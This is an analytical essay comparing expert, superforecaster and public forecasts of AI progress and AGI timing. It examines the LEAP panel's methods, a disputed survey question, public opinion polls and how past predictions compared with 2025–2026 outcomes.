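Many of LEAP's questions also have a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer, so the institute can score forecasts and pay prizes for accuracy. It uses the Brier score for yes-or-no events. For a quantity, such as the share of American working hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030, panelists give three values that they think the truth has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The scoring rewards honest answers. At the 25% mark, the penalty for a value that is too high is three times the penalty for one that is too low by the same amount, so panelists can expect to score best by giving the figure they really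 think has a 25% chance of being too high. The organisers hope to learn whether people who do well on questions about next year also have distinctive views about 2040.

Panelists also give written reasons, which totalled 1.7 million words in the first three waves. Two experts drew opposite conclusions from the years since ChatGPT's release. One saw nothing to justify expecting rapid progress in the next five years, and the other called the recent progress "qualitatively immense".

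Forecasters' reasons can change how we interpret their numbers. In the fifth wave, the median superforecaster expected AI to overtake superforecasters on a forecasting test by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did, and the institute's summary called superforecasters the most bullish group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that many of them thought an early win would mean little. The test compares AI systems with a fixed human score from 2024, has many questions on weather, sports and financial data, and gives the systems repeated attempts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to play down an AI win, but the institute's full report contains the same caveats.

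### Who is on the panel

In the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. The institute wanted people policymakers were likely to consult. It invited highly cited computer scientists and the lead authors of top-rated conference papers, economists who study growth and technology, and research staff from think tanks. It also asked invitees to recommend others, including two they expected to disagree with.

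The institute recruited the superforecasters mainly through Good Judgment, which keeps a list of them. Most had finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. The institute invited 67, and 60 took part. Most of the 1,400 members of the public had worked hard in the institute's earlier studies, and the institute recruited some additional older Republicans and people without a degree. Murphy and colleagues weight the public's answers to match the American population, but people who stick with a study for weeks are unusual in ways that weighting by age or party can't correct.

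The experts probably include some working engineers. The institute listed private AI companies that had raised at least $500 million, such as Databricks and Waymo, and randomly picked engineering and research staff whose contact details it could find. These people made up about two-thirds of its first industry list. The published results group engineers and scientists together under "industry", so readers can't tell how many engineers joined or what they think. Many in the group are clearly researchers, since the 59% with available citation counts had a median of 9,100 citations. An engineer who uses AI to maintain a bank's software had no obvious way onto the list.

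Industry was also the hardest group to recruit:

| Group the institute recruited from | People on the full list | Completed at least one survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |

(The totals differ from those above because the institute later reclassified people by their current employer and added others, such as those whom colleagues had recommended.)

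Staff of the top AI companies made up 18% of the people first invited but 8% of those who answered. Several panelists also skip questions on which they have inside information, so the results on a subject may leave out the people who know most about it.

Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of the four groups, and few were statistically significant. In Field's interviews, by contrast, company researchers saw a clearer path to automated AI research than academics did. That contrast may be partly due to how Field found participants. But only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so LEAP could easily have missed a difference that exists mainly at those companies.

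LEAP has better evidence than ESPAI on another worry about selection. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that has put money and effort into AI safety, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who replied. The institute defined such ties broadly, including anyone working on AI safety. Correcting for this alone would count each of them as about half a respondent and everyone else as about 1.2. When Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers for this and other traits, the main results barely changed, so this overrepresentation, at least, does not seem to explain the panel's forecasts.

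### A conditional date for AGI

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

1. In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, across all sectors, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that such people do.
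2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This is an easier target than ESPAI's HLMI in two ways, because it excludes physical work and lets the machine cost more than a person. It is harder in another way, because the machine has to beat people who are better than most of their profession. A footnote in the same publication describes AGI more loosely, as a commercial system that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That version raises the human standard and sets no limit on cost.

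Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of LEAP's members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The year 2050 is easy to misread as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. It applies only to the futures in which a majority does agree before 2100, and the experts gave a 20% chance that this won't happen. To get the overall chance by any year, one has to multiply by 0.8:

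| Year | Chance if a majority agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them gives a date of about 2057. A smooth curve would probably give a slightly earlier date, because the chance per year is falling by then. The same calculation for superforecasters needs the year by which they give a 75% chance, which the institute's summary leaves out, but their overall date must also be later than 2047.

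Even 2057 is only a rough figure, because the 80% and the 2050 are separate medians and may come from different people. An invented panel of three shows what can go wrong:

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if it comes before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Eli | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Fay | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 30% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, but the median of the three people's own probabilities is 30%. The institute has every panelist's answers and could calculate the overall date properly.

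ESPAI's 2047 is better compared with LEAP's 2057 than with its 2050, because ESPAI did not tell respondents to assume that HLMI would arrive. On that comparison, the LEAP experts look about ten years more cautious, even though they answered two and a half years later and their target excluded physical work. The difference may come from who responded, since two of LEAP's four groups are economists and policy researchers. The need to convince half the panel may also have pushed the date back.

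The interval from 2039 to 2065 probably understates how far expert opinion is spread. In earlier waves, Murphy and colleagues calculated such figures by taking the median of everyone's 25% values and the median of everyone's 75% values. The result describes how unsure a typical expert is and says little about how much experts disagree with each other. The two combine as follows:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's average forecasts

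Across the first three waves, each part made up about half of the total variance. If the same is true of AGI, the full spread would be about 1.4 times as wide as one expert's own uncertainty, because spread grows with the square root of variance.

The three-year gap between experts and superforecasters is small by comparison. There is also no strong reason to prefer either group's date, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists performed about equally well in the institute's 2022 contest.

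The groups were further apart on a question about METR's time horizon. Asked when AI would manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. For the end of 2026, however, all three groups gave medians between 3 and 3.5 hours. People who disagreed by nine years about one milestone were half an hour apart on where things would stand that December. (METR measured a model at just over three hours before the survey had even closed.)

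### The same people nine months later

The eighth wave was also the first to repeat a summer 2025 question about AI's effect on society by 2040. Panelists placed this effect on the "technological Richter scale" devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Each panelist divided 100% among the levels, and the institute used this split to calculate that person's average.

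There were 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The figures for the public come from its own repeat respondents.

| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Because these are the same people, newcomers can't have caused the rise, which was modest. Most participants (74%) stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved further up and 11% moved further down. These large changes nearly cancelled out, which two surveys of different people could not have shown.

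The change is clearer in the level each person thought most likely. Among experts, the share choosing "technology of the century" grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" in 2025, but by 2026 they too most often chose "technology of the century".

About 400 experts and superforecasters took part in the first three waves, so many are missing from this comparison. If people who found the subject overblown left sooner, the remaining panel would be more impressed by AI than the original one, though this alone would not make individual members raise their forecasts. Nobody will be able to check the answers, because the institute considers the question too subjective to score.

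It also can't show whether experts now expect AGI sooner. Despite the title of the institute's summary, the repeated question was about AI's impact, and the summary gives no earlier AGI forecast from the panel to compare with 2050.

### A share mistaken for a probability

The most disputed number from LEAP comes from its first wave. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can write a novel good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, compress years of research into months or even days, and do freelance programming at least as well as any human. The institute originally reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

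The institute had instead asked panelists what percentage of LEAP's members would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Yarrow Bouchard noticed the mismatch, and titotal set out the argument in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

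Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, they expect 86% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, they expect 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. The institute scores such answers by squared error, so the best answer is the average share, weighted by how likely each case is:

best answer = (0.23 × 86%) + (0.77 × 20%) = about 35%

This person should answer 35%, although their probability is 23%. Working backwards from an answer of 23% shows how little it reveals without knowing what the person thinks of the panel:

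| Share expected to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share expected to choose "rapid" if it is not | Chance of rapid progress implied by an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 86% | 20% | about 5% |
| 60% | 5% | about 33% |

The original wording was right only in the first case, where the panel never makes a mistake. Few panelists are likely to have done these sums. The question, with its three scenarios, ran to more than three pages, and titotal suspects that many people gave their own probability of rapid progress instead. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. If most did the same, 23% could be close to the truth, but nobody can tell from the answers.

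The institute corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP members to choose the rapid scenario. It still defended its way of asking, arguing that people in 2030 may well disagree about whether progress was rapid, and that a vote by the panel at least gives the institute a result it can use for scoring. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, added that someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully predict what colleagues will say.

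The need for scoring is a good reason to ask about the vote, but it doesn't explain why the institute didn't also ask panelists for their own views. As titotal points out, someone who expects half the panel to choose "rapid" might think the future is uncertain, or might just think the panel will answer at random. The institute could tell these apart by first asking for each person's own probability of each scenario, and then for a prediction of the vote, which it could still score.

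Karger also argued that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, because each rested on several pieces of evidence. That is mostly fair. One finding was that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* covered this contrast. In the same waves, the median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030 and gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by then. The 2026 forecast for AGI, with an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, supports the contrast more strongly than the 23% did, though it does not establish which group was right.

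The AGI question in the eighth wave was better worded, because it asked panelists for the probability that a majority would agree rather than the size of the vote. Their answers still depend partly on how they expect the panel to vote. Someone certain that AGI will exist by 2060 might answer less than 100% if they expect LEAP's members to still be arguing over the definition, as people already were in 2026.

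### An ambitious slow scenario

Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario contained a great deal of progress, which left no scenario in which AI hardly improves. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours. It can write literature reviews at the level of a capable doctoral student and settle most customer complaints. In some modern homes, robots make coffee and load the dishwasher, though more slowly than people and with occasional help.

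In a comment on titotal's article, Bouchard puts the chance of all this by the end of 2030 at well under one in 1,000, and notes that Metaculus forecasters, who tend to be optimistic about AI, did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. The comparison is not exact, because the Metaculus question sets conditions that the scenario does not. Panelists also had to judge which scenario would be the best match overall, so a low probability for the whole list matters less than it seems to. A world with useless robots could count as slow progress whether or not it had excellent programming tools.

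The more serious worry is that the choice of scenarios affected the answers. People given three options often treat the middle one as normal, and here the middle scenario included taxis that could drive themselves anywhere a human can. A panelist with no firm view might therefore have predicted faster progress than if the list had begun with a world much like 2025. This is plausible, but the published results can't show how large the effect was. One of the report's authors replied that some people, unlike Bouchard, thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. If so, panelists who gave the same answer may have disagreed about what AI could already do.

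The institute still used scenarios in the ninth wave. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes how the institute asked panelists to assume particular levels of AI progress so that it could estimate how much danger rapid progress would add. If the slowest of those levels is as ambitious as the slowest in the first wave, the estimate will leave out any danger that comes from reaching it.

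## How experts and the public differ

In the first three waves of the LEAP panel, the public's median forecast was for less progress than the experts' in 71% of comparable cases and for more in 21%. But in earlier surveys that asked when machines would match human abilities in general, the public gave dates decades earlier than researchers did. Whether technical people seem to expect AGI sooner or later than everyone else therefore depends on the question.

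### Surveys in which the public gave earlier dates

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) offers the most direct comparison. It surveyed 200 authors from two leading AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of The Conversation, a site for news and comment from universities. All three groups estimated when HLMI, in its older, less demanding sense, would arrive. The median reader gave it a 50% chance by 2039, compared with 2061 for the AI experts and 2065 for the robotics experts. The readers gave it a 90% chance by 2060, a year before the AI experts' date for a 50% chance.

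The dates given by The Conversation's readers were consistent with their other answers. Everyone surveyed had first judged which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation within two decades. The readers picked 36.5 on average, the AI experts 31.1 and the robotics experts 29.0, and people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) early tended to pick more occupations. But The Conversation's audience is not typical of the public, since 85% have a degree and 40% report an income of at least $100,000.

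Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed a broader group of 2,000 Americans in 2018. They asked how likely it was that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person within 10, 20 and 50 years. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their report, gives median answers of 54%, 70% and 88%. Combining the answers by ESPAI's method gives a 50% chance by 2026. Asking for probabilities within fixed periods tends to produce later dates, so if anything it should have made the public look cautious.

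The 2019 survey of researchers by Zhang and colleagues is the most useful comparison because it used almost the same definition as the survey of the public. Researchers gave an even chance of AGI by 2060, 34 years later than the public did.

The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, obtained even shorter estimates. In mid-2023, its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey asked 1,099 American adults to guess how many years it would take to create the first AGI. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) explains that the survey deliberately left AGI undefined to capture whatever people understood by it. The reported medians exclude people who answered "never". *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) summarises the AIMS results as showing that the public expects general intelligence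 and superintelligence within two to five years. The latest AIMS round, from late 2024, asked when AI would be sentient but produced no newer estimate for AGI.

Specialists had been far more doubtful about superintelligence a few years earlier. Walsh describes a 2016 poll of AAAI fellows by the AI researcher Oren Etzioni. None of the 80 who replied expected superintelligence within ten years, and a quarter said it would never come.

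Other polls of Americans also found early expectations, though the timing varied. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reports that 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. The institute calls the first figure a majority, though it is just under half. The polling firm Public First found that 55% expected AI to reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s.

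### Eight-hour software tasks

The order of the groups reversed in spring 2026, when LEAP asked its much more specific question about eight-hour software tasks.

| Survey | What people dated | Public | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh, 2017 | Machines can do most professions as well as a typical person | 2039 | 2061 (AI), 2065 (robotics) |
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | Machines beat the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks | 2026 | 2060 (researchers in 2019) |
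| AIMS, 2023 | AGI, undefined | Two to five years away | Not asked |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI completes eight-hour software tasks | 2037 | 2030 (experts), 2028 (superforecasters) |

The public's late date doesn't seem to come from a low opinion of current AI. The Forecasting Research Institute gave the longest time horizon at the start of the survey as 1.5 hours, and the median member of the public expected it to double to 3 hours by the end of the year, a little over eight months later. At that pace, the horizon would reach eight hours by the end of 2027. Even if it grew by a constant number of hours each month instead, it would reach eight hours in the first half of 2029.

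The public's median was 2037. Either these respondents expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or they answered the two questions without comparing them. The experts and superforecasters also gave later dates than their forecasts for 2026 implied, but by a much smaller margin.

The question about eight-hour software tasks covers one kind of work, and a person could consistently expect AI to do that work long before AGI arrives. Expecting AGI within five years but AI that can do these tasks only in 11 is harder to reconcile. But no survey has shown that the same people believe both, because different members of the public answered the two questions. The institute's summary of the 2026 wave gives AGI dates for experts and superforecasters but not for the public, whose answer would be the most useful comparison.

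### Why the order reverses

Precise questions probably make people think about particular obstacles. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar reversal in a survey for the Pew Research Center. In that survey, 64% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in general over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of AI experts. But only 33% of the public expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 62% of the experts. People can easily picture a lorry on an icy road, but "jobs" and "human-level AI" are too general to picture. LEAP's public members were similarly cautious about driverless taxis, expecting them to provide 12% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, compared with the experts' 20%.

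The pattern has exceptions. The public was more likely than the experts to expect job losses among musicians, teachers and doctors, so asking about specific occupations is not enough to make the public more cautious. Experts may simply know more about progress in self-driving vehicles, while non-experts may rely on what they have seen on the road.

LEAP's public members, most of them veterans of earlier forecasting studies, may also reason more carefully about dates than the people who answered AIMS. Their attitudes were unusual, with 42% expecting AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% in Pew's sample. Differences in timing and wording may account for some of that gap. But an attentive sample doesn't guarantee late dates. Walsh's readers were well educated and interested enough to finish a long questionnaire, and they still gave early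 dates for HLMI.

Part of the AIMS result must come from respondents having different ideas of AGI, since the survey spelled out the abbreviation but didn't define it. Two years is a reasonable guess for someone who pictures a somewhat better chatbot. In the 2024 round, 17% of the nationally representative sample believed that sentient AI already existed, and another 38% weren't sure.

A difference in definitions can't explain the 34-year gap between the public in 2018 and researchers in 2019, because both groups read nearly the same definition. GovAI makes a weaker argument for the same conclusion, reporting that a 2017 pilot survey produced similarly early dates using the researchers' stricter definition of HLMI. But the wording it prints describes a computer as intelligent as an average person, a lower standard than beating people at every task. Respondents may also have ignored the definitions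 they were given, as researchers sometimes seem to do.

Many of the public's answers are probably guesses by people who had no opinion until someone asked. The 2018 survey's results include a forecast from all 2,000 respondents, although 18% chose "I don't know" when asked whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity. A Pew researcher told 80,000 Hours that when Pew offers "not sure" as an answer, the percentage choosing it reaches the high teens or low twenties on some questions. AIMS invited guesses by beginning its question with "If you had to guess".

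Guesses from people with no real opinion can give a survey an early date even if everyone else expects a late one. Suppose 60 of 100 respondents have no idea and give a 50% chance of HLMI within ten years, while the other 40 have thought about it and give 10%. The median is 50% and the average is 34%, and both make the group look far more confident of early HLMI than its informed members are.

The 2018 medians rose from 54% for ten years to 70% for 20 years and 88% for 50 years, so people did not just write 50% each time. But anyone who starts with 50% for ten years has to give at least 50% for the later dates, and the first guess could have influenced the rest. Asking half the respondents about the 50-year date first would show how much the order of the questions affects the answers.

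Guessing explains the AIMS answers in a similar way, since someone with no idea is likely to name a small round number of years. It explains Walsh's results less well, because his readers' dates correlated with their views on 70 occupations, which would be surprising if they had picked the dates at random.

People often attribute the difference between experts and the public to press coverage, but there is little direct evidence for this. Walsh's readers reached his survey through an article about an AI system beating professional poker players. The article also discussed a study of automation by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who had classed 37 of the same 70 occupations as at risk. The readers' median was also 37, which could be a coincidence, but they had just read about the study.

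AIMS surveyed the public a few months after ChatGPT became famous, so excitement may have shortened those forecasts. But in 2018, when AI was in the news much less, Zhang and Dafoe's respondents also gave early dates. And if coverage alone made the public expect rapid progress, LEAP's public members should have been among the optimists in 2026, but they were not. A fairer test would compare the forecasts of people who had and had not read the same news, which none of these surveys did.

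Vague questions and guessing together best explain the evidence. People without a settled view find it plausible that "human-level AI" will arrive soon, but they are more doubtful that AI will soon do a specific task they can picture. A single median also hides disagreement within the public. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) surveyed Swedes and used latent class analysis, which sorts people by their pattern of answers, to identify groups with different expectations.

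### Attitudes to AI

The public expected advanced AI earlier than experts did in some surveys and later in others, but was less favourable to it throughout. Disliking AI evidently doesn't depend on thinking it will arrive soon. In 2018, when Americans expected HLMI very soon, 34% thought it would be harmful on balance and a little over a quarter thought it would be good. In 2026, LEAP's public members expected slower progress than its experts and were less hopeful about AI's effects.

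Pew made the largest comparison of attitudes between August and October 2024. It surveyed 5,410 American adults from a panel recruited by randomly sampling home addresses, and weighted their answers to match the population. To find experts, McClain and colleagues listed authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 or 2024 and looked for those living in the United States. Respondents had to confirm that they lived there and that their work or research related to AI. Pew did not weight the 1,013 expert replies, because nobody has reliable figures for the whole profession.

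The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, so the survey's experts could include people who study the social effects of AI and have never trained a model.

| View | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
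| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |
| Worry more that regulation will be too weak than too strict | 56% | about 60% |

Experts and the public were more than 30 points apart on almost every question about benefits, but they nearly agreed on control and regulation. An expert who expects AI to do a lot of good can still want the government to regulate it. Similar shares of both groups were highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI (70% of experts and 66% of the public). The public's view of personal benefit was less settled than it appears in the table, because a third said they were unsure.

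In the more recent LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found that 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years. This is close to Pew's 56%, although the two surveys chose their experts differently. Superforecasters were the most positive, at 69.8%, even though most of them don't work in AI. About two-thirds of experts and a similar share of the public thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

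*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 US adults conducted on 24–28 September 2026 by the AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 8% said too slowly, and a quarter said the pace was about right, with a sampling error of plus or minus 2.9 percentage points. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too fast" (76% compared with 54%), but similar shares of both parties gave high priority to keeping AI under human control and protecting workers.

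That 64% describes the pace of AI development people want, not when they expect AGI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Researchers in the 2023 ESPAI round were slightly more likely to want faster progress than slower, though their opinions may have changed since then.

### Knowledge, sex, income and employer

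Technical training appears to affect long-range forecasts more than short-range ones. Zhang and Dafoe's public sample included 195 people with a degree in computing or engineering:

| Median chance of HLMI | Computing or engineering degree | No such degree |
|---|---|---|
| By 2028 | 50% | 54% |
| By 2038 | 70% | 70% |
| By 2068 | 73% | 88% |

The 195 graduates were more doubtful than the public about the distant date but barely differed from the public on the nearer ones. Their forecasts were far from those of the researchers, whose median in the 2023 ESPAI round was a 10% chance within ten years, though under a stricter definition. Many of the graduates may not have been practising engineers, but the result is still a reason not to assume that engineers share the forecasts of people who publish AI research.

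Zhang and Dafoe used a regression on the same survey data to partly separate the influences on attitude. It estimates the link between each trait and support for developing HLMI while holding the other traits constant. Men, people with programming experience and people with family incomes above $100,000 were each more supportive, so the programmers' greater support was not just due to higher incomes or a larger share of men. Technical people in this sample were more favourable to HLMI but slightly less certain that it would arrive in the long run.

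The effect of familiarity with AI is less clear. In late 2024 Pauketat and colleagues compared their nationally representative sample with 1,510 people from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. In the Prolific group, 64% had talked with an AI system, compared with 29% of the representative sample. The Prolific group saw less risk from AI, but differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI did not reliably account for the gap. Using AI may affect people's views less than whatever leads them to join Prolific.

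Pew found a large difference between men and women, especially among experts. It reported that 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 22% of men and 12% of women in the public. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the experts were men. If half had been women, and each sex's answers had stayed the same, the overall share of positive experts would have fallen from 56% to about 50%. The larger share of men among the experts therefore explains only about six or seven points of the 39-point gap with the public. Female experts were three times as likely as women in the public to be positive.

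It is much less certain whether men and women in the field also give different AGI dates. Gruetzemacher and colleagues tested this in their 2018 survey of conference attendees, but only seven of their respondents were women.

Income and education are related to what people stand to gain from automation. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* cites a European survey in which 40% of people who had difficulty paying their bills most of the time held negative views of robots and AI. It also cites an American survey in which 38% of people with postgraduate education thought automation had helped the country's workers, twice the share among people without a degree. Better-educated people may understand the technology better, or they may have benefited more from it. Pew's experts have a similar reason for optimism, since they earn their living from AI and three-quarters of them expected to benefit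 personally. They may still be right about AI's effect on the country, but the survey can't show how much of their optimism comes from knowledge and how much from self-interest.

In Pew's expert survey, McClain and colleagues found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. People who trust companies may be more willing to work for them, or working there may increase their trust. Company staff are probably the closest group in the survey to practising engineers, but they also include scientists and managers.

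There is little evidence that being an engineer affects a person's forecast. In one of their comparisons, Gruetzemacher and colleagues estimated that engineers expected to wait about 68% longer than company founders for a single AI system able to do 90% of paid human tasks. But a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in five even if the two groups agreed.

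## How the forecasts have fared

Nobody can score forecasts of when AGI will arrive yet, but many of the people who made them also forecast smaller events, and the outcomes of some were known by December 2026. AI had mostly progressed faster than they expected, and far faster in mathematics.

The forecasts below come from ESPAI's 2024 round, the LEAP panel and an online survey about 2025, whose results appear in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The odds in the second line come from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Two lines show forecasts Todd made as a LEAP panelist. He was more optimistic than most of the panel on both, so the typical panelist missed by more. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and Cybench are sets of test problems in advanced mathematics, competitive programming and cybersecurity, respectively.

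| Question | Who forecast it, and when | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI solve an open problem of Millennium Prize rank? | ESPAI authors, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Will AI solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem? | LEAP experts, August–September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 | September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 | Online survey, around the end of 2024 | 40% | 40.7% |
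| Cybench score at the end of 2025 | Online survey, around the end of 2024 | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd, August 2025 or later | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | Todd, August 2025 or later | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | LEAP, April–May 2026 | 3 hours (public), 3.4 (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
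| Share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | Most of LEAP, 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |

Only the first FrontierMath forecast was close, partly because of its timing. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, people who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model gave a median forecast for the end of 2025 that o3 exceeded in 2024, when it scored 24%. Those who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts.

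The time-horizon forecast was nearly out of date when the survey closed. In November 2026 METR reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). It had been about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Those figures are for 50% success, so they can't be used to resolve LEAP's question, which is about 80%. But they can be compared with the forecast of the company researcher in Field's interviews, who expected 40 hours by about the spring of 2027. At METR's rate, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to 40 in about two months, so that forecast was about right or slightly slow.

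### Mathematics

The forecasts were furthest off on open problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, proves that the standard equations for the motion of fluids can break down. A fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. A group of AI agents, with about 10,000 working at once, found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

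A second Millennium Prize problem followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that dozens of people compiled the code within a day, two separate tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent programs checked the reasoning. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution nobody could sensibly date.

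ESPAI forecast that such a result would take about 29 years, but it came after 21 months. Todd, who follows AI closely and had access to the LEAP panel's questions, gave it a 7% chance by December 2027 and calls that "woefully off". He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

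How much the AI did alone still matters for some forecasts. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035, but the question required an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. OpenAI's staff moved agents from other problems to this one when it looked promising, and passed useful ideas between groups. Alpöge guided Claude for months. By contrast, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes from press coverage that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. A strict judge could therefore keep the Metaculus question open for some time, though hardly until 2035.

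### Who was furthest out

In October 2026 Todd ranked the groups by how well they had forecast the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. His rule of thumb is that whatever the leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

Todd belongs to the panel he was grading. He had also argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype, so a finding that nearly everyone predicted progress too slow supports his position. But he publishes his own misses, and two of his five formal forecasts were far too low. The company leaders' place in the ranking is the least reliable part, because their loose public remarks can't be scored the way a panelist's probability can.

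In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for a four-month tournament on threats to humanity, which closed a month before ChatGPT came out. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the institute found that the two groups had done about equally well overall. This result may not contradict Todd, because the tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, also from the institute, reports that both groups guessed too low on three AI benchmarks.

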